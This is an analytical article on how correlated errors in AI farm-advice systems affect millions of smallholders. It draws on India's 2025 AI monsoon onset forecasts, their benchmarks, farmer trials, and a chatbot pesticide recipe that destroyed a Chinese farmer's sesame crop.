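# Shared errors in AI farm advice: what happens when one model advises millions of smallholders

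## How a shared error differs from scattered errors

AI farm advice is guidance that software produces and sends to farmers, usually by phone, on what to plant, when to sow or how to treat a pest. The software, called an advisory system, recommends an action and leaves the decision to the farmer. Governments and charities build these systems chiefly for smallholders, who farm small plots, often about two hectares or less, mostly with family labour. *Building AI-based advisory services for smallholder farmers* (Collis, Kinyua and colleagues, 2026) cites a world total of more than 570 million farms, most of them family-run and smaller than two hectares.

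The older source of technical advice is the extension service, a public or charitable body whose agents visit farms, hold field days and run demonstration plots. These agents are scarce, with fewer than one per 750 farmers in India and fewer than one per 1,000 in Kenya, according to Collis and colleagues, who used documents from 2019 and 2012. Other counts for India are worse. Suresh, in *Streamlining Public Agricultural Extension in India*, cites a 2017 government committee's national figure of 1,162 farm holdings per extension official, ranging from 249 in Jammu and Kashmir to 3,162 in undivided Andhra Pradesh. The committee's norms were 400 holdings in the hills, 750 on irrigated land and 1,000 on rainfed land. Meera and Sulaiman, in *Public Agricultural Extension under Strain and Its Hidden Opportunity Cost*, report that agriculture departments have filled 91,288 of their 143,863 positions,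 or about one officer per 1,600 holdings. For Kenya, Kanyadudi (2024), in *Invest in agriculture extension services for overall growth*, gives one officer per 1,093 farm households, while a report cited in The Standard's *Making agriculture 'cool' again* gives one per 1,500 farmers. Kenya's Ministry of Agriculture and Livestock Development, in its *Kenya Agricultural Sector Extension Policy* (2023), repeats a target of one per 600 by 2029. The national figures differ partly because some are per household and others per farmer or holding, but no national count for either country is close to one per 400, the ratio both Kenyan articles give as the recommended level.

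The World Bank's *Can AI give small scale producers the right advice?* reports that tools combining AI with human advisers cut the yearly cost of extension from around $5 per farmer to under $1. The cost falls because all users share most of the system. Collis and colleagues follow a sample question through it. A bean farmer in Embu County, Kenya, phones to ask when she should plant. One model transcribes her Swahili and another translates it into English. A classifier identifies the question as one about beans that needs a weather forecast, which it requests from an outside provider. A language model then combines the forecast with planting calendars from the retrieval corpus, the documents the system searches before it answers. The reply goes back through translation and speech synthesis in five to eight seconds. If the transcription model gets a word wrong, one farmer gets a bad answer,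 but if the planting calendar is wrong, every bean farmer who asks that month gets one. A shared error is a mistake of the second kind, which reaches many users at once because their advice has a common source.

AI laws mostly do not distinguish shared errors from scattered ones. They generally assign a system to a risk tier, which determines its legal duties, according to its purpose. This approach is called use-case classification. Software that screens job applicants tends to be placed in a high tier and software that suggests a sowing date in a low one, which seems reasonable for a single farmer choosing a single sowing date. Whether grading by purpose misses harm that comes from the number of people a system reaches depends on some simple probability and on what happens in a farming district when many crops fail together.

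### The arithmetic of correlated mistakes

Suppose N farmers act on a system's advice, and each receives wrong advice with probability p in a given season. Let K be the number harmed. The average of K is Np whether or not the errors are related, because the average of a sum is always the sum of the averages.

The spread around that average does depend on how the errors are linked. Each farmer contributes a variance of p(1−p). Each pair of farmers also contributes a covariance of ρp(1−p), where ρ is the error correlation: how far one user's bad advice predicts another's, from 0 (independent) to 1 (all wrong together). Since N farmers make N(N−1) ordered pairs, the total is

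Var(K) = Np(1−p)[1 + (N−1)ρ].

If one farmer has received bad advice, the probability that any other farmer has received it too is p + ρ(1−p). This equals p when there is no correlation (ρ = 0) and 1 when the correlation is perfect (ρ = 1).

Suppose there are ten million farmers and an error rate of 1%. That many farmers is realistic for one national system, since Kenya's digital register held over 7.2 million at the end of 2025, according to the ministry's draft *Kenya Agricultural Data Information and Digital Agriculture Policy* (2026).

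| Error correlation ρ | Chance that a second farmer's advice is wrong when a first farmer's is | Average number harmed | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 100,000 | about 315 |
| 0.1 | 10.9% | 100,000 | about 315,000 |
| 1 | 100% | 100,000 | about 995,000 |

If errors are independent, almost every season has between 99,000 and 101,000 victims. A government could plan for that as it does for road accidents, with a compensation fund of roughly constant size. If errors are perfectly correlated, the average is still 100,000 victims a season, but 99 seasons in 100 have none, and in the remaining one all ten million farmers are victims.

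Even a very small correlation between errors greatly increases the standard deviation. At ρ = 0.0001, a value that no survey of farmers would detect, the standard deviation is already about 10,000, some thirty times its value under independence. This is because N multiplies ρ inside the bracket, so the correlated part dominates as soon as ρ is well above one in ten million. As N grows, the standard deviation settles at a fixed share of all users, about 3% when ρ is 0.1 and p is 1%, so adding users does not average the problem away.

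Farmers' own judgement keeps ρ below 1 even when everyone receives identical advice. Suppose that N counts everyone who receives the advice, that the system has a small probability of being wrong for all of them, and that each farmer decides independently whether to follow it. The correlation in harm is then close to the share who follow, or about 0.3 if three farmers in ten do. Independence is a generous assumption. In a survey of more than 800 users that Collis and colleagues describe, half of those who had not applied the advice blamed a lack of money or of supplies such as seed and fertiliser. Neighbours tend to run short of both at the same time. Still, the relation is awkward for anyone who promotes these systems, because each gain in farmers' trust also raises the correlation of their mistakes.

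### When the average itself goes up

If losses simply add up, correlation between errors does not change the expected harm. If each farmer harmed by an error loses one unit, the expected loss is 100,000 units at any value of ρ. The ten million farmers would lose the same amount on average whether one model or a thousand unconnected, equally fallible advisers served them. A regulator who cared only about average losses could therefore ignore whether errors are shared.

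This changes if the loss is convex, meaning that it more than doubles when the number of people harmed doubles. A simple illustration is a total loss of

K(1 + 10K/N),

a shape close to one that economists have used for bank failures. The bracket is what each victim loses. A farmer who fails almost alone loses about one unit. If a tenth of all farmers fail, each of them loses two, and if everyone fails, each loses eleven.

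If errors are independent, K stays close to 100,000, or 1% of farmers, so each victim loses 1.1 units and the expected total loss is about 110,000 units a season. If errors are perfectly correlated, all ten million farmers lose 11 units each in one season out of a hundred. That is 110 million units, or an average of 1.1 million a season, ten times the expected loss under independence at the same error rate. Because the total loss is quadratic in K, its expected value depends only on K's mean and variance, and for a correlation ρ between 0 and 1 it is approximately 110,000 + 990,000ρ. A correlation of 0.1 raises the expected loss to 209,000 units.

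To do as well overall as independent advisers who err 1% of the time, the single model must err about a tenth as often, or in one season out of a thousand.

That factor of ten comes from the 10 in the formula, which is there to illustrate the mechanism and is not an estimate. If it were 1, a universal failure would double each victim's loss, and the single model would need to err only half as often as the advisers it replaces. The comparison therefore depends on how steeply real farm losses rise when more farms fail together. Shared errors are also harder to measure, however steeply losses rise. One season with many thousands of farmers is enough to measure the rate of independent errors well, but if errors are perfectly correlated, a season provides only one observation. A model that fails one year in a hundred has about a 90% chance of no failures in its first ten years, so a clean record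 over that period gives a ministry little evidence about whether its model fails one year in a hundred or one in a thousand.

### Why farm losses may be convex

The best evidence concerns help between neighbours. Townsend (1994), in *Risk and Insurance in Village India*, examined how well villagers were protected against a bad harvest or an illness. He used records from 1975 to 1984 on 40 households in each of three poor villages in India's semi-arid south. Villagers can farm scattered plots, store grain, sell bullocks or land, borrow, or accept gifts from relatives. Townsend tested the combined effect of these methods rather than each one separately. If a village insured its members perfectly, it would be as if they pooled their harvests and shared out the total. Each household's consumption would follow the village average and would not respond to its own luck.

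Townsend found that insurance within the villages was not perfect, but it was close. Household consumption moved with the village average, and once he allowed for that average, a family's own income, sickness or unemployment made little difference to what it consumed. In one of the three villages, the landless were less well protected than their neighbours. Even so, this is a lot of insurance for people so poor, and it suggests that when only one farmer loses a crop, that farmer's family may eat almost as well as its neighbours.

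Sharing worked on this scale because harvests in these villages did not fail together. In Aurepalle, one of the three, profits from castor, the main cash crop, varied so much that their standard deviation was as large as their mean. But the correlations between returns to different crops went as low as 0.09, and the correlation between returns to castor on black soil and on red soil was only 0.37. Even rainfall differed from plot to plot. But pooling cannot increase the total being shared. Townsend calls shocks that reduce this total uninsurable, and in a year that is bad for everybody, each household's consumption falls with the average.

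A shared error in farm advice is a shock of this kind. If one system tells a whole village to sow ten days too early, it replaces farmers' varied guesses, some of them right, with a single wrong date, and nobody has a surplus to lend. A bad recommendation on castor doesn't affect sorghum or paddy, so a village with Aurepalle's mixture of crops would keep part of its insurance. Kanzara, where most households planted some cotton mixture on similar soil, would keep less. Relatives elsewhere and travelling lenders can also help a village through a failure that stops at its boundary, but not if the same system has misadvised the whole region. This suggests that losses rise more steeply once an error spreads beyond the village, and more steeply again once it spreads beyond the region that might have helped. Townsend's data don't show how steep each stage is, because he studied ordinary variation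 in harvests, not region-wide mistakes.

Several other mechanisms also make a shared error more harmful than scattered ones, though the case for them here rests on economic reasoning, not measurement. A farmer whose seedlings die can often sow again if she can buy seed, but dealers stock only enough for a normal year. If a thousand farmers need to resow in the same week, the seed will run out while the planting window is closing. Food prices rise after a widespread failure, just when the families who lost their crop have to buy what they would normally have grown. A village lender can let one borrower wait until next year, but if nobody repays, he has nothing to lend and may go out of business. A family that sells its bullocks to get through a bad year gets a poor price if the whole district is selling bullocks. These effects would matter a great deal if a third of the farmers in one district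 went wrong, but would not be noticeable if the errors affected 1% of farmers scattered over a country.

### What works the other way

Higher prices hurt people who buy food and help those who have some to sell. Suppose that a harvest falls by 10% and the price rises by 20%. A farmer with a full crop earns 20% more than usual, and farmers as a group earn 8% more, because 0.9 times 1.2 is 1.08. A moderately widespread error could therefore reduce total farm income by a smaller percentage than it reduces the harvest, or even raise it. But most of the extra income goes to farmers who did not need it, while those who lost everything have no crop to sell and must pay more for food. The gain also disappears as ρ approaches 1, since a high price does not help farmers when no one has a harvest. Where imports hold the price steady, the harm to buyers and the gain to sellers are both small.

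Public relief also reduces the extra harm of a shared failure. A ministry or an aid agency is likely to notice a failed district and send food or seed, whereas a hundred thousand failed plots spread over a country look like ordinary bad luck and attract no help. In this respect, a farmer may be better off if the neighbors' crops fail too. The benefit depends on how fast the relief comes, because seed that arrives after the planting window has closed is of little use.

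The larger reply is that the calculation above gave the single model and the scattered advisers the same error rate, p, and there are good reasons to think that present advice is often poor. Meera and Sulaiman describe Indian field officers who spend their days on subsidy claims and data entry, so farmers get generic advice and officers lose their skill at diagnosing problems. The Kenyan ministry's draft digital policy refers to "inconsistent, outdated, duplicated or unverified messages". Many farmers see no official adviser at all. The share of Indian farm households with technical support from extension workers or the district extension agency fell from 6.2% in the 2012–13 monsoon season to 3.1% in the 2018–19 season, and the rest relied on neighbours, the media, their own experience or the dealer who sells them pesticide. None of these sources gives an error rate, but a figure well above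 1% would not be surprising. If scattered advice misleads 10% of farmers, its expected loss under the same convex formula is about 2 million units. A single model that is wrong for everyone one season in a hundred has an expected loss of 1.1 million, which makes it clearly the better choice.

Human advice was never fully independent either. Kenya's Ministry of Agriculture and Livestock Development concedes in its extension policy that people have seen the public service as top-down and "uniform (one-size fits-all)". India's service was built as a similar hierarchy, which passed recommendations from research institutes down to villages. A mistake at the top could reach every farmer, although it will not have spread everywhere, because some agents garbled, adapted or ignored their instructions. So ρ = 0 is seldom the right comparison for a new AI system.

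Officials regard the remaining independence among advisers as a defect. Kanyadudi lists conflicting messages to farmers among the failings of Kenyan extension, and Kenya's Ministry of Agriculture and Livestock Development regrets in the draft digital policy that scattered providers prevent "a single trusted national source" of agricultural knowledge. When two advisers contradict each other, at least one is wrong, but the other may well be right, and then some farmers still get good advice. A single national source might well lower the error rate p, but it would also raise the correlation ρ. Under the illustrative loss function, a country that starts with an error rate of 1% and a correlation of 0.1 and moves to a correlation of 1 is better off only if its error rate falls more than fivefold.

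## AI monsoon forecasts for 38 million Indian farmers

In May 2025 India's Ministry of Agriculture and Farmers' Welfare began texting farmers an AI forecast of when the monsoon rains would reach their area. The texts went to 38.8 million farmers in 13 states, according to a minister's written answer to parliament reported in Agri Times' *Government pilots AI-based local monsoon forecasting to aid Kharif sowing* (2026). That is nearly four times the ten million farmers in the illustration above, and a single system produced every forecast. The first season went well. The researchers who built the system published its methods and errors in detail, so we can examine how often such a system errs and how many farmers one error would reach.

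### From rain gauges to text messages

Farmers without irrigation sow their main crop around the start of the monsoon. The best-known forecast of that date has long been for Kerala, at India's southern tip, where the monsoon first reaches the mainland. But *Designing probabilistic AI monsoon forecasts to inform agricultural decision-making* (Aitken, Masiwal and colleagues, 2026) points out that the date in Kerala has little correlation with the start of the rains in the rest of the country. The University of Chicago Institute for Climate and Sustainable Growth, which led the ministry's choice of models, reports that farmers would hear the news from Kerala and then often wait for rain on their own land. By the time the rain came, it could be too late to change crops or plant more land.

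Aitken and colleagues first defined onset, the local start of the rains, based on what seedlings need. Onset is the first day of a five-day wet spell that brings at least as much rain as a typical one in that place. No ten-day stretch within the next 30 days may have less than 5 mm of rain in total. The team also ignored any rain before the monsoon's declared arrival in Kerala, because farmers in focus groups did not regard April and May showers as monsoon rain.

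The team then tested six AI weather models and one conventional one against Indian rain-gauge records. Conventional models solve the equations of physics on supercomputers. AI models learn from decades of past weather to predict atmospheric conditions a few hours ahead, then run repeatedly on their own output to forecast days or weeks ahead. The team chose AIFS, from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, which learns entirely from data, and Google's NeuralGCM, which combines a physics-based core with neural networks.

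These two models were chosen for more than their accuracy. *Decision-oriented benchmarking to transform AI weather forecast access* (Masiwal, Aitken and colleagues, 2026) explains that they also had to run quickly on real-time data, keep some accuracy several weeks ahead and seldom miss a season's onset altogether. Another Google model, GenCast, did as well or better on several measures, but it needed about a hundred times as much computing, so the team could not test it on as many past years.

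The third step was to blend the two models with historical rainfall. For each area, the team calculated the odds of onset from the onset dates since 1900 and updated them each week that the rains had not yet come. In one area of central India, the historical record alone gives a 9% chance that the rains will start in the week after 26 June, but the chance rises to 42% if they have not started by that date. Any farmer can see whether it has rained, so a forecast is useful only if it does better than the updated odds. A regression then combined these odds with the rainfall forecasts from AIFS and NeuralGCM to give the probability of onset in each of the next four weeks. The regression could give an AI forecast more weight for the coming week than for the fourth.

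Blending also helped overcome a limit of the AI models. To know 30 days ahead that an onset is genuine, a forecaster would need to predict 60 days of rainfall, which no current model can do well. The regression instead gives less weight to a predicted wet spell at times of year when early rain has usually not lasted.

The ministry sent the forecasts weekly by text message, in five languages. Precision Development (PxD), a charity that runs phone advice services for farmers, designed and tested the wording, and the state of Odisha added voice calls to nearly a million people. The messages drew on probabilities because farmers differ in how much risk they can take. A 30% risk of a false start to the rains may be acceptable to a family with a salary but may be too high for one that lives off a single field. Aitken and colleagues prove that accurate probabilities serve every farmer at least as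 well, on average, as a yes-or-no message built from them.

Giving farmers probabilities also reduces the correlation between their errors, which this proof does not consider. Ten thousand farmers who trust a message to sow now will all sow, but if they hear that the chance of lasting rain is 60%, some will sow and others will wait, so a bad outcome does not harm everyone. This helps only if the probability is about right. If the true chance is 30%, the message still pushes every farmer in the same wrong direction, towards sowing.

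The team divided the country into grid cells about 200 kilometres across and issued forecasts for 28 of them, so on average about 1.4 million farmers in each cell got the same odds. Even an error in one cell would affect too wide an area for neighbours to insure each other in the way Townsend measured, and relatives in the next district would probably have received the same forecast.

It is uncertain how many farmers acted on the texts. In phone surveys in Madhya Pradesh and Bihar, between 31% and 52% of farmers said they had changed their planting decisions, including land preparation, sowing dates, and the choice of crops and inputs. If the correlation in harm is close to the share of farmers who follow the advice, as in the simple case above, it would be roughly 0.3 to 0.5. That is probably too high. Government call centres ran the surveys, which may have encouraged farmers to say that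 a government forecast had been useful, and there was no comparison group to show how many would have changed their plans anyway. Also, not every change would have exposed a farmer to loss if the forecast had been wrong.

### Why a false alarm is the dangerous error

A false alarm here is a forecast that lasting rain will start when it does not. Seeds planted in response germinate in the first showers, and the seedlings die if a dry spell follows. The farmer then loses the seed, the labour and perhaps the best of the planting season. *Can we create a 'race to the top' for weather forecasts* (Aitken, Tippett and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for forecast standards, adds that farmers harmed in this way are less likely to trust later forecasts, even better ones.

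The opposite error does less harm. A farmer who expects the rains too late may sow late, plant less or choose a lower-value crop. *Beliefs, forecasts, and investments* (Burlig, Jina and colleagues, 2025) compared district harvests with monsoon onset dates from 1997 to 2022. When the monsoon came about a week and a half later than usual, rice yields fell by 1% to 1.7% and cotton yields by 2.6% to 4.3%. These figures are for late rain, not late sowing, so they are only a rough guide, but they suggest a loss much smaller than a whole harvest.

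False alarms are also the error most likely to cause convex losses, because they set off the rush for scarce seed described above, whereas farmers who sowed late do not need to buy seed again.

### What the benchmark found

Masiwal and colleagues designed their test to reveal false alarms. Many earlier studies started each trial forecast a fixed number of days before a known onset, which makes false alarms hard to detect. Masiwal and colleagues instead ran forecasts twice a week from the beginning of May, as a working service would, and compared them with the average historical date. They defined onset more simply than the later blend did, as the first substantial wet spell after 2 June, the median date the monsoon reaches Kerala.

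In the core monsoon zone, a belt across central India whose states have more than 200 million agricultural workers, most raw AI models forecast the monsoon's onset 1–15 days ahead with errors about two days smaller than those of the historical average. These results are for 2019 to 2024, years that most of the models had not trained on. The models also missed fewer onsets, but their rate of false alarms, the most harmful error, was about the same as that of the historical average.

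When forecasting 16–30 days ahead, most models did no better than the historical average and some did worse. A few, including GenCast and the conventional model, kept some advantage up to about three weeks ahead. No model was best in every region and on every measure.

The models' probabilities were also too high, meaning that the monsoon's onset usually happened less often than they predicted. An overconfident forecast can make sowing look like a reasonable gamble when it is a bad one. Because the bias is in the same direction for every farmer, their different attitudes to risk do not cancel it out. The blend largely corrected this bias. Aitken and colleagues found that its probabilities were well calibrated both in 2000–2024 and in an older test period, 1965–1978, so events given a 30% chance happened about 30% of the time. Its forecasts were also somewhat better than the updated historical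 odds up to four weeks ahead in the recent period and up to three weeks ahead in the older one.

These results rest on few independent events, because each place has only one onset a year. The core monsoon zone contains about ten of the benchmark's large grid cells, so the six test years give about 60 onsets. But the same weather systems cross neighbouring cells, and Aitken and colleagues warn in their proposal for standards that forecasts made at the same time for different places are not fully independent. The tests therefore measure the average error well, but they give a poor estimate of how often the forecasts for most cells are wrong together, which matters most for a shared error.

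### How blended models could err together

The usual reason for blending models is that their errors partly cancel. Suppose that two models are equally accurate, each with an error variance of σ², and that the correlation between their errors is r. The variance of the error in their average is

σ²(1 + r)/2.

Averaging two models' forecasts halves the error variance if their errors are uncorrelated, but removes only a tenth of it if the correlation is 0.8. Two models that fail in the same seasons are hardly better than one, and their agreement may give forecasters false confidence.

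AIFS and NeuralGCM probably share some errors. Both learned mainly from ERA5, a reconstruction of past global weather that the European Centre produces by combining observations with a physical model. NeuralGCM took its rainfall data from the satellite-based IMERG instead, which should make their errors less alike. But when Masiwal and colleagues compared both data sets with Indian rain gauges for the onset season, they found that ERA5 had too little rain in the north-west and too much in the south-east, and that IMERG had the same pattern in a weaker form.

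Both models also lacked current data on distant ocean temperatures, which influence the monsoon's onset. AIFS does not use sea surface temperature. NeuralGCM does, but real-time values were not available, so the team supplied long-term averages. In a year when ocean temperatures are unusual, both models could therefore err in the same direction, except where the ocean has already changed the winds and humidity from which the forecasts start. This is an inference from the models' design, and testing it would take more seasons.

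Testing can also miss shared weaknesses. Aitken and colleagues argue that checking a model trained on ERA5 against rain gauges is not an independent test if both datasets cover the same years, because both record the same weather. For the same reason, if a model was trained on global weather up to 2022, only later years provide a completely fair test in any country. There are very few such years for AIFS.

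The blend's designers took precautions against shared errors. Their regression includes terms that reduce its confidence where the sources tend to agree for a common reason. The rain-gauge record, which begins long before the AI models' training period, pulls the forecast towards what has usually happened. In 2025 the two models also started from different estimates of the current weather, one American and one European. But the regression learned from the 2000 to 2024 seasons how much the sources overlap, so it can correct for the usual overlap and not for one that appears only in a season unlike any of those. The rain-gauge record is also least helpful in an unusual season.

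### The pause of 2025

In the national programme's first season, the monsoon reached the mainland on 24 May, eight days early. It moved north for about a week, then stopped for more than two weeks. According to the University of Chicago Institute for Climate and Sustainable Growth, the early start had led most people to expect early rain in their own areas too.

AIFS and NeuralGCM both predicted the pause. Their forecasts from the weather of 20 May showed heavy rain in the south in late May, followed by almost three dry weeks over much of central India. Masiwal and colleagues scored the two models over the core monsoon zone throughout the run-up to the rains. An onset forecast counts as a false alarm if it is off by more than three days in the upper half of the table, or more than five days in the lower half.

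| 2025 season | Historical average date | AIFS | NeuralGCM |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1–15 days ahead** | | | |
| Average error | 6 days | 2.3 days | 2.5 days |
| False-alarm rate | 17.5% | 3.8% | 8.2% |
| Onsets missed | 39% | 18.5% | 17% |
| **16–30 days ahead** | | | |
| Average error | 6 days | 6.8 days | 4.9 days |
| False-alarm rate | 28.6% | 34% | 29.9% |
| Onsets missed | 17.6% | 23.9% | 11.8% |

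Up to two weeks ahead, both models were far better than the historical average, including on false alarms. Beyond two weeks, both gave slightly more false alarms than the historical average, even in this successful year. The blended forecasts that farmers received scored about 20% better than the historical odds across all lead times.

The pause is a strong argument for a central forecast. Without one, farmers would have relied on the same news from the south, which pointed towards sowing early, just before a long dry spell. The realistic alternative to the AI system was therefore another, worse shared error. It is unknown how many farmers the forecast saved from a failed sowing. The economist Michael Kremer, who co-directs the Chicago initiative behind the forecasts, said that such programmes probably earn farmers more than $100 for each dollar the government spends, but he said this before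 the surveys of how farmers had used the messages.

The programme also sent some messages late, for reasons that had little to do with the models. In seven grid cells, the rains had started, by the team's definition, before any message went out. In five more, one of the messages went out one to three days after the start. This was partly because the ministry kept sending forecasts until the Meteorological Department, which uses a different definition, had declared the monsoon's arrival over at least half of a cell. Aitken and colleagues left these late messages out of the 2025 scores because they don't measure the model's quality. For farmers, a late message is still a fault in the service, and like a wrong forecast it affects everyone in the cell. The harm here was probably small, because people could see that it was raining.

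### Two trials of what farmers do with a forecast

A trial in Odisha accompanied the 2025 programme. According to *Monsoon Onset Forecast Dissemination to Farmers in India*, an entry in PxD's experiment registry, the team assigned 57 blocks (subdivisions of a district) to receive voice calls and text messages, and 61 blocks to receive only texts. The team then surveyed 1,007 farmers in the first group and 1,051 in the second about their planting and harvests. Because all the farmers were due to get the texts, the trial can measure the effect of adding calls but not the effect of the forecast itself. PxD lists the trial as completed but gives no results.

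The better evidence comes from an earlier trial in the state of Telangana, with a different forecast. In 2022, Burlig and colleagues randomly assigned 250 villages to three groups. They offered 100 villages a forecast of the monsoon's onset, 50 villages insurance against a late monsoon, and the other 100 neither. The forecast came from the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, and farmers received it about a month before the rains. Before making the offers, the team asked each farmer to spread ten beans over a calendar to show when they thought the monsoon was likely to arrive.

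Farmers' expectations of when the monsoon would arrive differed by as much as four weeks, and almost half of the variation was between people in the same village. Such independence protects a district from a shared mistake. The forecast reduced it only slightly, bringing farmers' expectations 26% closer to the true date, or two or three days. Most farmers seem to have treated the forecast as one more piece of evidence and kept much of their original opinion.

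Their actions changed more. The forecast was for an average monsoon, so it was good news for farmers who had expected late rain and bad news for those who had expected it early. On a combined measure of land, cash crops and spending, farmers with good news invested 0.31 standard deviations more than similar farmers without the forecast. Farmers with bad news invested 0.08 standard deviations less, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.256), although they clearly cultivated less land. *Long-Range Forecasts as Climate Adaptation*, a summary by Burlig, Jina and colleagues of an earlier analysis, puts that cut at 22%. In the same earlier analysis, good news led farmers to cultivate 15% more land and spend about a third more on inputs. Across all groups, the forecast raised food consumption per person by 7%.

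These figures suggest that farmers respond more to good news, meaning a forecast of an earlier monsoon, than to bad news. If so, they would act most readily on the kind of forecast that can turn out to be a false alarm, with rain predicted too early, and that is the error that costs them most.

The trial could not measure that cost, because the 2022 forecast was right. The forecast had also been right in each of the ten years before, but when the method was tested on past data from 1965–2015, it was correct only 73% of the time. At that rate, the chance of ten correct forecasts in a row is about 4%, so either the method has become more reliable or the run was partly luck. If 73% is the better guide, the forecast is wrong in about one year in four. That is far more than the 1% error rate in the illustration above, though some of the misses will have been small or in the less harmful direction.

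Enrolling more farmers in the experiment would not have solved this problem. Aitken and colleagues give the example of a forecast with an 80% chance of a regional flood. The flood either happens or it doesn't, so the experiment measures the forecast's value for only that outcome, however many farmers take part. They conclude that researchers should look at whether farmers change their decisions, since that shows whether the information was useful to them. This works only if the probabilities are accurate, because when a forecast is wrong, a larger change in behaviour means more harm.

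### Trust and wages

Farmers could protect themselves from a bad forecaster by ignoring it, and Rosenzweig and Udry (2013), in *Forecasting Profitability*, found that Indian farmers do. They studied a much older forecast, the Meteorological Department's yearly prediction of total monsoon rainfall, which is accurate in some parts of India and useless in others. In villages where it had predictive power, a forecast that was more favorable by half a standard deviation raised spending at planting time by two-thirds. Farmers in other villages did not respond to it. Rosenzweig and Udry (2019), in *Assessing the Benefits of Long-Run Weather Forecasting for the Rural Poor*, found that migration and rural wages also respond to the forecast where it is accurate.

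This is reassuring, but it describes a forecast the department has issued in some form since 1895, so farmers have had generations to learn whether it works where they live. A new AI system has no such record, and farmers may judge it by the reputation of whoever sends it. Burlig and colleagues chose a well-known agricultural research institute as their partner in Telangana for this reason. One good season can also win a lot of trust. A farmer in Madhya Pradesh told the Chicago institute that the 2025 forecast had encouraged him to plant more lucrative crops. He said he had passed it on to others and would rely on such forecasts in future.

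In Rosenzweig and Udry's model, farmers invest more after a favourable forecast when forecasts are more reliable, so failures become rarer but each one costs more. If the failure rate falls from one year in four to one in eight, but farmers stake three times as much, the average loss from failed forecasts rises by half. Good years also pay more, and Rosenzweig and Udry find that average profits rise strongly with accuracy. But they also find that profits vary more for farmers who use the forecasts than for those who have none. They quote a news report about a farmer in Maharashtra who spent nearly 25,000 rupees on seed and fertiliser in 2012 after the department predicted a normal monsoon. His fields then dried out. He had 60 acres, and a smallholder would have had less to fall back on.

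Forecasts can also harm people who never act on them. *Rainfall Forecasts, Weather and Wages over the Agricultural Production Cycle* (Rosenzweig and Udry, 2014) followed rural workers and wages from 2005 to 2010. When the department predicted good rain, fewer men left their villages to look for work. A rise of one standard deviation in the forecast cut men's migration by 1.1 percentage points, from 16%. Wages at planting time fell by about 2% because more workers were available. If the rain was then poor, more workers competed for a smaller harvest, so harvest wages fell further than they would have without the forecast. Landless labourers bore this loss, though a law that guarantees public work in rural areas softened it.

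This is some of the most direct evidence that losses from a shared error grow faster than the number of farmers who share it. One farmer who wrongly expects good rain does not change local wages, but a whole district making the same mistake lowers them, which reduces the income even of people who planted nothing. The theory behind the 2025 programme leaves this out, because Aitken and colleagues assume that each farmer's decisions affect only that farmer's own returns. The Telangana trial would not have detected the effect, because a few farmers in each of 100 villages are too few to change wages or crop prices. When the forecast is right, the same effect helps by keeping workers where there will be work.

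### The forecasts of 2026

In May 2026 the India Meteorological Department launched its own AI forecasts of when the monsoon will arrive locally. They cover 3,196 blocks in 15 states and one union territory, mostly in areas where farmers depend on rain, according to *IMD Launches AI Monsoon Forecast Model* (Mukherjee, 2026). Every Wednesday the department issues onset probabilities for up to four weeks ahead. The new system combines AI with conventional weather models, and the government had said in March that it would add physics-based models from the Indian Institute of Tropical Meteorology. Adding them could make shared errors less likely, because models built on physical equations do not depend on the same training data as AIFS and NeuralGCM, though they have biases of their own.

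The finer map reduces shared errors less than it may appear to. A forecast for each of 3,196 blocks can reflect local differences that a 200-kilometre cell hides, but one system still produces them all, and if it misjudges the monsoon's progress, it will be wrong in hundreds of neighbouring blocks at once. The department is also distributing the forecasts through the agriculture ministry's software interfaces and Agri Stack, the government's digital platform for farming. Private apps and chatbots could all draw on them, and a farmer who checks two services might mistake the same forecast for two independent opinions.

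The department separately forecasts the monsoon's arrival in Kerala. An error in that forecast would not be evidence against the block forecasts, which predict a different event in different places. It would also matter less than a similar error in the block forecasts, because few farmers outside the south can plan a sowing date from the Kerala forecast.

To judge the block forecasts, evaluators need a record of every forecast as the department issued it, including false alarms, scored against rain gauges. The Chicago team kept such a record in 2025 by posting its forecasts in a public archive as it made them. Aitken and colleagues propose this as a standard for all large forecasting services. They also want reviewers to examine the text that farmers receive, since shortening a good forecast to a single date can turn it into bad advice. Even a full record of the 2026 season would show only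 how the system performed in one monsoon. A staggered roll-out, with some blocks randomly chosen to receive the forecasts later, would also show how the forecasts affected harvests that year.

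## Farm-advice chatbots and their measured errors

In 2026 a 67-year-old farmer in Chuzhou, in eastern China, lost 150 mu (10 hectares) of sesame after following a chatbot's recipe for killing weeds and pests. According to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese farmer kills 25 acres of crops*, the farmer, a Mr Wu, distrusted the app at first but came to rely on it after months of useful answers. The recipe combined two weedkillers with insecticides. The day after he sprayed it, both the weeds and the sesame seedlings died.

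When Wu asked the chatbot what had gone wrong, it pointed to one of the weedkillers, and agricultural experts agreed. English-language reports mistranslate the chemical's name, but it is probably fomesafen, which soybean growers spray against broadleaf weeds, and sesame is also a broadleaf plant. TechRadar's *Farmer ends up killing 25 acres of his crops after trusting AI* adds that the chatbot, unnamed in the article, displayed a warning that its output might be wrong and needed checking.

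Ten hectares is more than a smallholder has, but smallholders ask chatbots the same sort of question. Whether other sesame growers received this recipe depends on how the mistake arose. A chatbot picks its words partly at random, so the recipe may have been a one-off error that the next farmer to ask would not have received. Or the model may have learned the mixture from texts about soybeans and may give it to anyone who asks about weeds in sesame. A repeated error of this kind is plausible because the chemical is normally used on soybeans. Asking the same chatbot Wu's question a hundred times would have largely settled which explanation is right, but neither report mentions anyone doing so.

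### Registering, asking and acting

A wrong answer harms only the farmers who ask the question and act on the reply. Governments usually publish the number of people who have registered or downloaded an app, which is much larger.

India's national system, Bharat-VISTAAR, went live on 17 February 2026 with a budget of 1.5 billion rupees, according to Tech Observer. Farmers can use an app or a website, or dial 155261 from any mobile phone to talk to a voice assistant called Bharati, according to The Free Press Journal. The system draws on crop advice from the Indian Council of Agricultural Research, forecasts from the Meteorological Department, and data on market prices and government schemes. It started in Hindi and English. In November the state of Telangana announced that its farmers would get the advice in Telugu (Andhrajyothy, 2026).

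It is hard to tell how many people use Bharat-VISTAAR. *How Bharat-VISTAAR Is Connecting 140M+ Farmers to Smarter Agriculture* (2026), by the government policy institute NITI Aayog, puts the number of land-owning farmers in India at about 110 million, fewer than the 140 million in its title. The larger figure is therefore probably the number of people the platform could serve, and the article gives no count of calls or questions. The World Bank's *Small AI Transforms Farming in India* (2026) reports more than three million downloads in a few months for MahaVISTAAR, a related chatbot in the state of Maharashtra, but people who downloaded it may not have asked it any questions.

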